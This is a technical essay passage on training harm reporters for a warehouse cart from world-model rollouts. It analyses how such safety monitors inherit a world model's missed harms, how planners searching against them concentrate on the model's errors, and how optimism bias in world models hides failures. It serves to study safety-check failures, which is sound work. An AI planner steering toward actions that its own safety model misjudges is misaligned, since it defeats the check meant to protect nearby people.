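Estimating p is harder, because the cart never meets the same situation twice. The usual solution is to group cases with similar predictions and check how often the event occurred in each group. *EGT* (2026), which predicts whether a robot will complete a path, does this with 650 simulated runs. In the group with the lowest predictions, the average predicted chance of success was 7%, and the robot succeeded 21% of the time. In the group where success was predicted with certainty, it succeeded 99.2% of the time. The second group matters more for safety, because about one run in 120 failed there without warning. Agreement within a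 group also doesn't show that any single prediction is right. A group with an average risk of 10% could be an equal mix of passes with no risk and passes with a 20% risk.

Too many collisions in the rollouts also cause problems. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a planner that overestimates risk can leave a robot frozen in place, while one that underestimates it breaks its safety limits. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests for both mistakes by counting collisions across rollouts. Its model generated a collision in 8% of rollouts from routine clips and in 86% of those that started half a second before a recorded accident. The rate should be higher before an accident, but every clip in that group ended in a crash, so the 86% can't be compared with the risk in all situations that looked equally dangerous.

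The real probability depends on what the sensors record. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, a robot arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either full of rice or empty. The bottle was empty in half of the training recordings. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a world model that used only camera images assigned a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A world model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once.

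The researchers call the camera-only model overly optimistic, and they are probably right. If a tilt is steep enough to empty a full bottle, and half of all bottles are full, a fair probability of a spill is about one half. But all 50 trials used a full bottle, so we can't tell from them how often a spill follows such a prediction when the bottle might be empty. The touch sensor changed the prediction, but it also let the robot feel the weight of the rice, so the model was now estimating the chance of a spill given that weight.

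### Telling the errors apart

To locate an error, engineers can carry out the actions, encode the resulting frames, and replace the imagined latents with these encoded ones. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in simulation in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*. They ran 300 candidate action sequences from the same starting state and ranked them by how close the predicted latent came to the goal's latent. They then compared this ranking with the true physical distances using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

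With LeWorldModel, the correlation was 0.464 for a jointed arm reaching for a target. It rose to 0.975 when the researchers used encoded latents of the real outcomes, so nearly all of the loss in correlation came from prediction. For pushing a block into place, the same change raised it from 0.193 to 0.631, so a sizeable part of the loss had another source. For moving a cube, it stayed near zero whether they used predicted or encoded latents. The fault in that task lies in the latents themselves or in using distance between them as a measure, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

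The cart's engineers could run the same test on their contact head, using recorded bumps against pallets. If the head detects the contact in the encoded frames but not in rollouts with the same actions, something went wrong after encoding. The world model may have predicted the outcome incorrectly, or the head may misclassify imagined latents because it was trained on encoded ones. Some rollouts will also miss the contact by chance if the outcome was uncertain.

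Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran into this ambiguity in *Where World Models Break*, when they searched for starting conditions that make world models fail. In one navigation case, the error in the predicted position rose from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. The error of the small network that reads positions from the latents rose only from 1.13 to 1.66, far too little to explain the failure. But they had checked that network on familiar latents, so they attribute their results to the world model's prediction and the network's reading of it together.

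Decoded video isn't a fully reliable guide to what a rollout contains either, because the image decoder can make its own read-out errors. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), a robot has to lift a block with irrelevant blocks nearby. In the decoded rollouts, the irrelevant blocks were missing or misplaced. The paper explains that the decoder made up the misplaced ones. If so, a head could likewise report contact with an object that the latent no longer contains.

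Hansen and Wang describe another kind of prediction error, in which rollouts look convincing but hardly depend on the action. Such a rollout can't show whether a given action would cause a collision, since braking and speeding up lead to nearly the same predicted future. Hansen and Wang test a model for this by shuffling the actions between examples. If the prediction error barely changes, its predictions hardly depend on them.

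Average prediction error is a poor guide to this problem. Min and colleagues split the error into a part shared by all actions from the same start and a part that differs between actions. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting only the differences between actions improved the ranking of actions more than correcting only the shared part. In a separate study with LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks, so which part matters more depends on the setting.

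Encoding loss is the hardest error to notice during training. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, prove that it can leave the prediction loss at zero. Suppose two actions from the same state lead to visibly different outcomes, but the encoder gives both outcomes the same latent. The dynamics model can then predict that latent for both actions with no error.

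Their remedy is to train another network to infer the action from the latents before and after it. If the two outcomes share a latent, this network can't tell which action was taken. When the actions a₁ and a₂ occur with probabilities p and 1 − p and consist of d numbers each, its mean squared error is then at least p(1 − p)‖a₁ − a₂‖²/d. Training to reduce this error pushes the encoder to give the outcomes different latents. In a block-pushing task with 24 visual styles, the method raised the success rate from 9.1% to 77.2%. But it only preserves differences that reveal the action, so the latent can still omit a worker who stands in the same place whatever the cart does.

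Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured a case in which a world model made predictions without the necessary information. They gave LeWorldModel single frames of a pole balancing on a moving cart, which don't show how fast anything is moving. A network trained to read the speeds from the model's latents did worse than one trained on shuffled answers. Yet the latents that LeWorldModel predicted ten steps ahead still explained 79% of the variation in the encoded latents.

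### An obstacle missing from the latent

Information can be missing from a latent because the encoder dropped it or because the camera never recorded it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove that a second encoder can recover only what the first one dropped. If the camera never recorded the information, the robot needs another sensor. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* describes a robot that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must not overheat the wax. Colour images removed an estimated 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80% for infrared images. With colour images alone, the robot's safety filter failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials.

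Mootz and colleagues designed their own experiment so that the images contained the information. A simulated ball rolls through a U-shaped maze with a block at a random position. The encoder receives two camera frames along with the ball's position and speed, so the block appears only in the frames. An action consists of five pushes and counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. A safety filter checks each action and brakes the ball if it rejects the action.

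They compared three places to use the safety labels. In the first design, a classifier trains on the latent of a finished world model, much like a decoding head. The second also uses the labels to train the world model. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate, smaller encoder on the labels.

To measure how well a latent separates safe from unsafe situations, the researchers grouped similar latents into 100 clusters and similar actions into nine bins. Each combination of cluster and bin is a cell. If cell j holds aⱼ safe examples and bⱼ hazards, then

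overlap = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells).

This is the share of safe examples that have a hazard in the same cell. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe actions to refuse every recorded hazard.

The filters the researchers tested are classifiers that don't use cells. Each gives every action a danger score and rejects those at or above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at the 11th lowest score among 598 hazards kept out of training, which limits the chance of accepting a new hazard of the same kind to 2%. They also built 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair have the same ball and the same action, and only the block's position determines whether the action is safe.

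| Measure | World model's latent | Labels added to its training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs in the same cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

The world model's latent held almost no information about the block. Its filter treated both scenes the same way in all 600 pairs, refusing the action in 484 and accepting it in 116. It still stopped most block hazards, but only because it refused so many actions in general. The world model's training already included a loss for recovering the action, like the remedy of Shi, Zhang and their colleagues, but the latent lost the block anyway. The filter worked on encoded latents without any rollout, so the information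 was gone before the world model predicted anything.

All three filters kept to the 2% limit or exceeded it by no more than chance could explain, but the first accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. Walls cause most hazards in this maze, and the filter could avoid those using the ball's position and speed. Similarly, the cart's labels could be accurate for shelves and pallets but far worse for workers, without much effect on their overall accuracy.

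The exact percentages depend on choices in the experiment. With 200 clusters, the overlap fell to 84–86%, 78–81% and 37%, in the same order. The share of safe actions refused also reflects how well each classifier trained. Even a classifier with access to the full physical state refused 25.9% of them, more than the one on the separate encoder. The study covers one maze and one world model, and the first two latents come from a single training run each. The scene pairs are the strongest evidence, because the two scenes in each pair differ only in the block.

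The researchers also had a planner steer the ball with each filter and with none. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, and 48% of all runs ended in a contact. With the filter on the world model's latent, contacts fell to 4%, but the planner reached only 39% of the goals because the filter kept stopping it. With the filter that used the separate encoder, the planner again reached 72% of the goals, and 7% of runs ended in a contact.

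## The argument that the reporter inherits the world model's errors

A harm reporter can process the camera frame with its own network instead of using the world model's latents, which lost the block in Mootz and colleagues' maze. That network might keep information about a block or a half-hidden worker. But its training labels still come from the world model, so the reporter can inherit the model's errors through them.

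### The premises

The argument rests on five premises:

- Each label is a function of imagined latents. Engineers compute it from a rollout, and nothing that later happens in the warehouse can change it.
- For some actions, the imagined outcome differs from the physical one.
- These differences depend on the scene and the action. Unlike random noise, they affect the same situations again and again.
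- Training fits the reporter to its labels.
- Held-out labels come from the same world model and head as the training labels, so they contain the same errors.

The first premise does not apply when engineers pair rollouts with measured outcomes, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues did. The claim that the errors depend on the scene is empirical, and the events that world models leave out follow patterns.

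*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a small case where all of this happens. A robot must avoid a failure region, but the world model's training data contains no examples of the robot entering it. When a rollout heads into the region, the imagined robot jumps to a safe place. A safety filter trained on such rollouts overestimates safety and can fail to prevent even known kinds of failure.

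A world model can also become wrong after training if the environment changes. *When World Models Lie* trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. Existing safety filters, trained on that model's rollouts, intervened too late, and the car hit an obstacle.

### What a fully trained reporter learns

Take one camera frame and one action sequence. As before, p is the real probability of harm, given what the camera shows. Let q be the probability that a rollout gets the label "harmful", including any mistakes by the head. If the reporter outputs the probability r, its average cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for yes-or-no labels, is

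loss(r) = −q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r).

The slope of this function is −q/r + (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = q. Squared error, the basis of the Brier score, is also minimized at r = q. So a reporter with enough capacity and enough labels, trained to convergence, outputs q. The real probability p doesn't appear in either loss, so training doesn't move the reporter's output towards p.

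To see where the gap between q and p comes from, let m be the probability that a rollout contains a harm, whether or not the head detects it. Then

q − p = (q − m) + (m − p).

The first bracket is read-out error and the second is prediction error. If the encoder has left the worker out of the latent state, the rollouts contain no collision with the worker, so the second bracket also includes encoding loss.

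Suppose the worker fades from every rollout, so m = 0. The head raises a false alarm in 1% of rollouts, so q = 0.01, and the real probability of harm, p, is 0.3. Read-out error is then +0.01 and prediction error is −0.30. The standard error in the estimate of q is about 0.01 with 100 labels for this situation and about 0.001 with 10,000. More labels bring the reporter closer to 0.01, but the gap of 0.29 between q and p remains.

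A held-out test can even give the wrong reporter a better score. On new decoded labels for this situation, a reporter that output the true value of 0.3 would have an average squared error of 0.094, while one that output 0.01 would have an error of 0.0099. Engineers who chose between them by this test would discard the reporter that is right about the warehouse.

Adding a few measured outcomes to the training set doesn't help much by itself. If a share λ of the labels for this situation is measured, the reporter learns to output λp + (1 − λ)q. With one measured label in a hundred, its output rises from 0.01 to 0.013. Engineers would have to give the measured labels far more weight, or use them in some other way.

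### How accurate the world model would have to be

The cart's engineers might reply that m must be close to p because their world model predicts each step almost perfectly. A standard result, related to the simulation lemma in reinforcement learning, shows how close the two have to be. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, derive a version for the probability of staying safe.

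The result measures error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose the model's next-state distribution is within ε of the true one for every state and action. Let Dₜ be the total variation between the model's and the world's distributions over whole histories of t steps. Both start from the same state, so D₀ = 0.

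Now imagine a mixed history that follows the real world for t − 1 steps and the model for the last one. It differs from the fully real history only in its last step, so the distance between the two is at most ε. It differs from the fully imagined history only in the first t − 1 steps. Applying the same last step to both can't push them further apart, so that distance is at most Dₜ₋₁. Adding the two distances gives

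Dₜ ≤ Dₜ₋₁ + ε, and therefore D_H ≤ Hε after H steps.

"The cart hits the worker within H steps" is an event, so its probability in the model and its probability in the world can differ by at most Hε:

|m − p| ≤ Hε.

With ε = 0.01 and H = 30, the bound is 0.30, so even if no rollout contains a collision, the real probability of one could be as high as 30%. That is too loose for an operator who wants to rule out a harm with a probability of one in a thousand. For the cart's ten steps, the bound is 0.10, which is still a hundred times too large.

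A better derivation tightens the bound only slightly. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much the two distributions overlap and show that at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step. The largest possible difference is then 1 − (1 − ε)^H, or 0.26 in the 30-step example. They also give a two-state example that reaches the bound. One system stays in its starting state forever, while the other moves permanently to the second state with probability ε at each step. If the first system is the world model, the other is the warehouse, and the second state is a collision, the model never generates a collision although the real probability reaches 26%. No further analysis can improve the bound without additional assumptions, so *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests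 that improvements have to come from how engineers train the model.

*RECREG* (2026) also uses the bound in reverse, to limit the error per step to the tolerated error in the harm probability divided by the number of steps. For a tolerance of 0.001 over 30 steps, the limit is about 0.000033, or one in 30,000. Meeting this limit would be very hard to confirm by testing. To show with 95% confidence that an event has a probability below one in 30,000 in a given situation, engineers would need about 90,000 trials of that situation without the event occurring.

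These bounds describe the worst case, and a model can do much better. Rabiei and colleagues trained a control program for a simulated quadrotor on a simplified model that ignores how long the aircraft takes to tilt. They then tested it on the full model, from 100 starting positions for each setting of the controller that tilts the aircraft. The aircraft left the safe area only when that controller was both slow and poorly damped.

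A stronger version of the reply is that the world model has to be accurate only where it matters. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents in general. An agent can succeed even if its model is completely wrong about things its task doesn't depend on, and a single badly modelled transition can ruin a worst-case guarantee without affecting most plans. But it also notes that such an error can go unnoticed until a long plan relies on a rare transition. The cart's world model could have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong about a worker stepping out from behind a shelf. To defend the labels, engineers would have to show that the model is accurate for the events that their recordings lack.

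### A worked example

Suppose the operator considers 10,000 action sequences, of which 500 would really harm someone. The world model generates a contact for 300 of these 500 and for 95 of the 9,500 harmless ones. The head detects 98% of contacts in rollouts and raises a false alarm in 1% of rollouts without contact. For simplicity, each sequence gets one rollout and has one definite outcome.

| Action sequences | Harmful in reality | Harmless in reality |
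|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 9,500 |
| Rollout contains a contact | 300 | 95 |
| Labelled harmful, contact in rollout | 294 | 93 |
| Labelled harmful, no contact in rollout | 2 | 94 |
| Labelled harmful in total | 296 | 187 |
| Labelled harmless | 204 | 9,313 |

On the world model's own rollouts, the head detects 387 of 395 contacts, a recall of 98%. But its labels flag only 296 of the 500 sequences that would really cause harm, a recall of 59%, and they raise 187 false alarms. A reporter that reproduced these labels perfectly would score 100% on held-out labels and still have 59% recall in the warehouse.

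Even with a perfect head, the labels would catch 300 harmful sequences, only four more than before. The rollouts for the other 200 contain no contact, so no head could detect it.

The overall frequency of harm doesn't reveal the problem either. The labels mark 4.8% of the sequences as harmful, close to the true rate of 5%. The world model generates too few contacts (3.95%), but the head's false alarms make up most of the difference. An operator who compared only the labeled rate with the true rate would conclude that the labels are well calibrated.

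The labels are still useful. Of all the sequences open to the cart, 5% are harmful. If the cart avoids everything labelled harmful, 204 of the remaining 9,517 are harmful, or 2.1%. So if the cart picked sequences at random, using the labels would more than halve the risk.

### Planners that search for actions rated harmless

A cart's planner looks for a sequence that gets the cart to its destination quickly and that the reporter rates as harmless, rather than picking at random. Passing close to the shelf at full speed saves time, but it is also how the cart would hit someone. Suppose all 500 harmful sequences are among the fastest 1,000. The reporter rejects 296 of them and, if it rejects harmless sequences at the same rate as elsewhere, about 10 of the 500 harmless ones. That leaves 694 permitted sequences, of which 204 are harmful. A planner that picks any of those 694 chooses a harmful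 one 29% of the time, nearly 14 times as often as a random choice among all permitted sequences.

The reporter is no less accurate in this example than before. The planner concentrates its choices where harm is more common, and the filter has already removed the harms that the world model can predict. Nearly all the remaining harms are ones the world model missed.

Searching harder can make this worse. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a survey, calls the planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model". A sequence can get a low predicted risk because it is safe or because the model underestimates its risk. The more sequences a planner compares, the more likely it is to find one whose risk the model greatly underestimates, even if the model's errors average zero over all sequences. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that a search can concentrate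 on such errors even when they are rare in the training data. According to *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), optimised action sequences also often differ from anything in training, which leads to large prediction errors.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect by carrying out a planner's best plan after every round of its search. The planner was the cross-entropy method, which draws 300 candidate action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws new candidates from a distribution fitted to them, and repeats this for 30 rounds. One of the world models was DINO-WM, which predicts the features that a pretrained image encoder extracts from a scene. They tested it on Wall, a task in which an agent has to get through a door into another room. Across 148 problems, the share of successful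 plans rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Wherever the researchers could compare a successful earlier plan with a failed final one, the model gave the failed plan the lower cost.

They repeated the test with 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, when the planner kept searching after finding a plan that would have worked, its final plan failed 14% to 68% of the time. In the other six, it failed at most 8% of the time.

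One precaution is to keep every action within the range seen in training. On Wall, this lowered the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16%, because the failed plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted badly. The cart's planner could likewise combine ordinary changes of speed and direction into a sequence that its model predicts badly.

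Tian and colleagues found that the failures on Wall came from plans that exploited a fault in the data, where the recorded positions disagreed with the images. They raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without changing the world model. A small network estimates the actions from the predicted latents, and the planner penalises plans whose actions differ from those estimates. These are goal-reaching tasks, so the results don't measure how often a planner finds a missed harm, although the planner selects its plans in the same way.

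The evidence from safety tasks is more mixed. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, warns that optimisers search for inputs where a learned model wrongly predicts complete safety. A decoding head outputs the distance to the nearest violation, and the planner must keep that distance large enough at every step. The planner starts from a sampled plan and improves it using the slopes of the learned networks, which makes its search more directed than sampling alone. On two simulated navigation tasks, it committed fewer violations in the main comparison than planners that drew 128 times as many samples, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. So a more directed search against a decoding head didn't lead to more harm here. But the method was much less safe without the sampled starting plan, and its training data included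 violations, which the cart's recordings of people do not.

The planner's choices also affect later training. A cart that avoids every sequence rated harmful never records that some were harmless, so new recordings won't correct those false alarms. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues) describes a related cycle in which hallucinated rollouts misdirect an agent's exploration, so it collects less useful data and the next round of training suffers.

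### Whether label errors average out

Engineers often train good models on labels that contain mistakes. If mistakes hit examples at random, a model that learns from many similar examples can settle on the right answer. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, call this property immunity. Suppose 10% of labels flip at random, whatever the scene and the true answer. Then

q = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

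The probability q is above one half exactly when p is, so the most likely verdict doesn't change. The ranking of the sequences also stays correct. But the probability itself does change, and a sequence with no risk gets q = 0.1. An operator who wants to reject anything with a risk above 1% would have to set the threshold at 0.108, which requires knowing how often labels flip.

Some of the errors in the worked example might average out in this way. If the head's mistakes fall on rollouts at random, the reporter will learn that contacts are very unlikely in those situations and stop copying the mistakes. In the best case, it would then perform as if the head were perfect, with 200 missed harms instead of 204 and 95 false alarms instead of 187. The remaining errors come from the world model, and averaging over more labels can't remove them.

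Zhu and colleagues make this distinction exact with a quantity called relative signal strength, which they define for each input. With two possible verdicts it is

(q − ½) / (p − ½), or 0 if this is negative.

If p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the strength is 0.25. The labels are weaker evidence than the real outcomes but support the same verdict, so more labels help. If q is instead 0.1, the strength is zero, and more labels only increase the reporter's confidence in the wrong verdict.

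They prove that if the signal is too weak on a share s of inputs, no method that learns only from such labels can guarantee an error less than s/2 above the best possible. More labels reduce only a separate term, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. The factor of one half comes from a learner that can identify the affected inputs and guesses on them. An ordinary reporter can't identify them and gets them all wrong. In the worked example with a perfect head, s is 295 in 10,000, or about 3%.

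Im and Grigas (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. They show that when the error rate varies between inputs, learning from noisy labels is impossible without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. Both papers also find that the simplest method, training as if the labels were correct, is about as good as any other in the worst case. So a more sophisticated training method can't be relied on to fix the cart's labels.

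Some kinds of input-dependent noise are still harmless. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) identifies conditions under which the noisy labels preserve the best verdicts, and others under which they preserve the ranking of inputs by risk. A world model that predicts every collision somewhat too rarely could meet the conditions for preserving the ranking. But if the half-hidden worker disappears from the rollouts, a sequence that would hit the worker gets a lower q than a harmless pass close to a pallet, so the ranking is wrong too.

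Every decoded label also violates another common requirement. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the label to be informative about the true answer at each input, not only on average. For the cart, the chance that a real harm gets the label "harmless" and the chance that a real non-harm gets the label "harmful" must add up to less than 1. But the world model generates each rollout from the frame and the actions, without any information about what the worker then does. For a given frame and action sequence, the label is "harmful" with probability q whether or not the worker really steps out, so the two chances are 1 − q and q, which add up to exactly 1. A human annotator who watched a blurry recording of the actual pass would do better, because the recording contains some trace of what happened. Decoded labels are informative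 about p only to the extent that the world model has already learned to make q close to p.

Experiments also show how this kind of noise concentrates on particular examples. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compared uniform noise, which is spread evenly across items, with a language model's mistakes, which repeatedly fell on the same ones. Many of those items were hard to classify, and the paper reports that corrupting such items doesn't necessarily do more damage. That finding would apply to the cart if the world model were wrong only about near misses. But if a worker vanishes from the rollout, the reporter can confidently label an obvious collision "harmless".

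### Whether the reporter can outdo its teacher

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than that model. If this happened here, the reporter might detect harms that the world model misses.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that for linear learners trained with squared error, the student filters out the parts of the teacher's error that it can't represent and inherits in full the parts that it can. In one of their examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, because the student can represent different amounts of the teachers' errors. A large network could easily learn a simple pattern such as "frames with a worker half behind a shelf are harmless". The reporter's capacity, which the operator wants for recognising subtle dangers,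 also lets it reproduce the world model's omissions.

Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data isn't always enough to tell whether the student will improve on its teacher. They construct two worlds with the same inputs and the same teachers' labels but different true answers. Training on the first teacher's labels makes the student better than that teacher in one world and worse in the other. Any method without clean labels will misjudge whether the student improves at least half the time in one of the two worlds. The proof covers only linear learners, but a large network doesn't have the missing information either.

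Other theory concerns teachers whose errors come from too little data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, assume that the teacher and the student could both represent the right answer, and that the student uses data more efficiently. If a minority group makes up the same share of the teacher's training data and of the data it labels, the student always outdoes the teacher once it has enough labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to outdo the teacher even with unlimited labels. For the cart, scenes with a half-hidden worker could be such a minority, since they are rare in its recordings but engineers may deliberately start many rollouts from them. The theory doesn't cover the harder case of a teacher that leaves out a whole class of events.

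Speech recognition provides a direct test, because researchers can count how many of a teacher model's wrong words the student repeats. Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, trained a student model on bank telephone calls transcribed by several versions of the Whisper speech recogniser. With ordinary supervised training, the student reproduced nearly 100% of the teacher's wrong words.

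They then tried a different method, where the student produces four transcripts of its own and training favours those closest to the teacher's. This student reproduced between 27% and 68% of the teacher's wrong words, depending on how many errors the teacher's transcripts contained. The weakest teacher got 26.4% of words wrong in its transcripts of the training calls. Its student had an error rate on test calls of 32.1% with ordinary training and 14.1% with the other method, which made the second student more accurate than its teacher.

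The method works because training compares the student's four transcripts only with each other. If all four contain the right word where the teacher has a wrong one, they all receive the same penalty, which cancels out. The student learns the teacher's mistake only if one of its own transcripts already contains it. With thousands of possible words, two different models rarely make the same mistake.

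This protection would probably be much weaker for a harm reporter. The reporter has only two possible verdicts, so when the label is wrong, there is only one wrong answer it can give. If a dangerous pass is labelled harmless and the reporter calls it harmless in one try out of four, that try is rewarded. The method could help a reporter that already recognises the danger almost every time, but such a reporter needs another source of knowledge about harm. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that the method doesn't work when the student can't yet produce the right kind of output, as with an English-trained student transcribing Hindi.

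Filtering out low-confidence labels doesn't solve the problem either. *Pseudo2Real* (2025), also on speech recognition, describes student models that inherit a teacher's consistent mistakes with particular accents. Filtering reduces random mistakes but leaves these patterns in place. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students of weak teachers still tend to perform worse than models trained on true labels, and that confidently wrong labels can badly disrupt training when conditions change. If a world model wrongly predicted an empty aisle, nothing in the rollout would lower the contact head's confidence that there was no contact, so a filter would likely keep the wrong label.

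### Whether real camera frames help

The reporter's input is a real camera frame, which may show the worker's elbow even if the world model's encoder discards it. The reporter could therefore detect a danger that never appears in the rollout, but whether it does depends on what training rewards.

If the encoder gives the same latent to a frame with the elbow and a frame without it, every action sequence has the same q for both frames. A fully trained reporter must then give both frames the same output, because the elbow, though visible in its input, doesn't help it predict the label.

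If the encoder keeps the worker's elbow but the dynamics model then loses the worker, the training data will pair many frames of a half-hidden worker with the label "harmless". Training on these frames can wrongly teach the reporter to treat such scenes as safe.

The objection is stronger when the reporter already has relevant knowledge. Engineers might build it from a large pretrained model that already treats a cart speeding towards a person as dangerous. At first, training on decoded labels might mostly teach it the format of the task and leave that knowledge intact. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports something similar in a small image network that learns from a simpler network's labels. When data is plentiful, the small network corrects some of the wrong labels early in training, but training for too long can make it worse again. If engineers stop training the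 reporter early, it might therefore miss fewer harms than its labels do.

To exploit this, engineers would need some measured outcomes to decide when to stop training, because the loss on held-out decoded labels can keep falling while the reporter unlearns the danger.

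## Which harms world models leave out

A harm reporter that copies its world model's errors is most dangerous if those errors tend to hide harm. If the model mostly erred by predicting harm that wouldn't happen, the cart would stop more often than necessary, but it wouldn't hit anyone. Researchers test which error is more common by giving world models actions that are likely to fail and checking whether the models predict the failure. Most of these tests use robot arms that drop or miss an object, so nobody would get hurt. The tests are still relevant to the cart because almost all recordings used to train the arm models show successful grasps, just as almost all cart recordings show the cart passing without contact.

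### Robot arms that should fail

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, started from recorded actions that complete a task and altered them so that the robot should fail. For example, they weakened the robot's grip, made it let go too early or tilted its wrist. They define optimism bias as the share of failing actions for which the world model predicts success anyway:

optimism = P(the predicted video shows success, given that the action fails in reality).

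They tested 12 configurations of robot world models and general video generators. An AI model judged each outcome by majority vote over seven late frames of the video, and the team reports that its automatic judges agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time. The six configurations that take motor commands predicted success for 51% to 87% of the failing actions, and the six that take instructions in words did so for 13% to 69%.

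The 13% figure is for Wan 2.1 and probably makes the model look better than it is. In a pilot study, human annotators judged only 7% of its videos of altered actions physically plausible. Yang and colleagues warn that such a model can look unbiased simply because it rarely produces a recognisable success.

In one case, the written instruction for Wan 2.2 described a humanoid robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton. In the generated video, the robot lifts the carton cleanly, and the carton looks normal in all 16 frames that the judge examined. The video would pass an image-quality check. But this case is weaker evidence about physical prediction than an ignored motor command, because video generators also get written instructions wrong for other reasons.

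MiraBench rests on the assumption that its altered actions fail. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by replaying actions with the same six kinds of alteration in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Of 1,680 replays in the main test, 1,196 still succeeded. Even at the strongest setting, overshooting the object caused a failure in 8 of 56 replays. MiraBench may therefore count some correct predictions of success as optimism, although it used other robots and its alterations may have been stronger.

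Xu and colleagues measured optimism only on the 484 replays that actually failed. They mainly studied Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images from the robot's actions and then predicts a value that estimates success. This value is comparable to a decoding head's output because the model computes it from the predicted future. With a threshold of 0.5, the released model rated 79% of the failures as successes.

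It also rated only about 70% of the successful replays as successes, so it slightly favoured the actions that failed. In matched pairs, successful actions got an average value of 0.603 and failing ones 0.601. The main fault is therefore that the value hardly depends on the action. Such a model misses failures if its typical value is above the threshold and raises false alarms if that value is below it. On LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, the same model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes but 99.7% of successes as failures. This is probably because the training target for the value shrinks by 1% for each step left before success, so a success 70 steps away has a target below 0.5.

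The cart's contact head would underestimate the chance of contact. Contact is so rare in the recordings that an output that barely depended on the action would stay far below 0.5.

Xu and colleagues found the same tendency with a real robot arm that had to move a cup. They adapted Ctrl-World, a video world model, to the scene using only recordings of successful attempts. For 65 of 71 verified failures, the predicted final image was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. In a later test with 15 failing actions, 13 of the predictions counted as successes by this automatic measure, while human raters judged 8 to be successes.

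### Fires, splashes and other accidents

*ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video generators predict actual hazards in homes, laboratories and factories. Each of its 909 test cases gives a starting image and an instruction, such as dropping frozen food into hot oil, but not the consequence. Of the 350 documented hazards behind these cases, 308 come from safety standards and guidance and only 42 from incident reports, though the team describes the cases as grounded in incidents.

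Six generators each produced eight videos per case. Three annotators scored whether a video kept the dangerous starting conditions, whether the robot carried out the action, and whether the documented consequence followed with the right severity. Even when only the best of the eight videos counted, Veo 3.1 met all three criteria in 13.3% of cases, Sora 2 in 7.4%, and the other four in none.

The generators often showed the dangerous action but not the resulting harm. Veo 3.1 preserved the conditions and showed the action in 515 cases, but the documented consequence followed in only 121 of them (23.5%). Three generators with openly available weights preserved the conditions and showed the action in 283, 229 and 242 cases, but none of their selected videos contained even partial signs of the consequence. These consequences don't always follow in reality either. For example, frozen food doesn't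 always make hot oil catch fire. But even if the chance were only one in ten, a faithful model would have shown the consequence in about 28 of the 283 cases.

Lai and colleagues also re-examined 1,385 videos in which the robot carried out the action and the annotators had scored the outcome zero. A different plausible hazard occurred in 8.5% of them, and the scene continued harmlessly in the rest.

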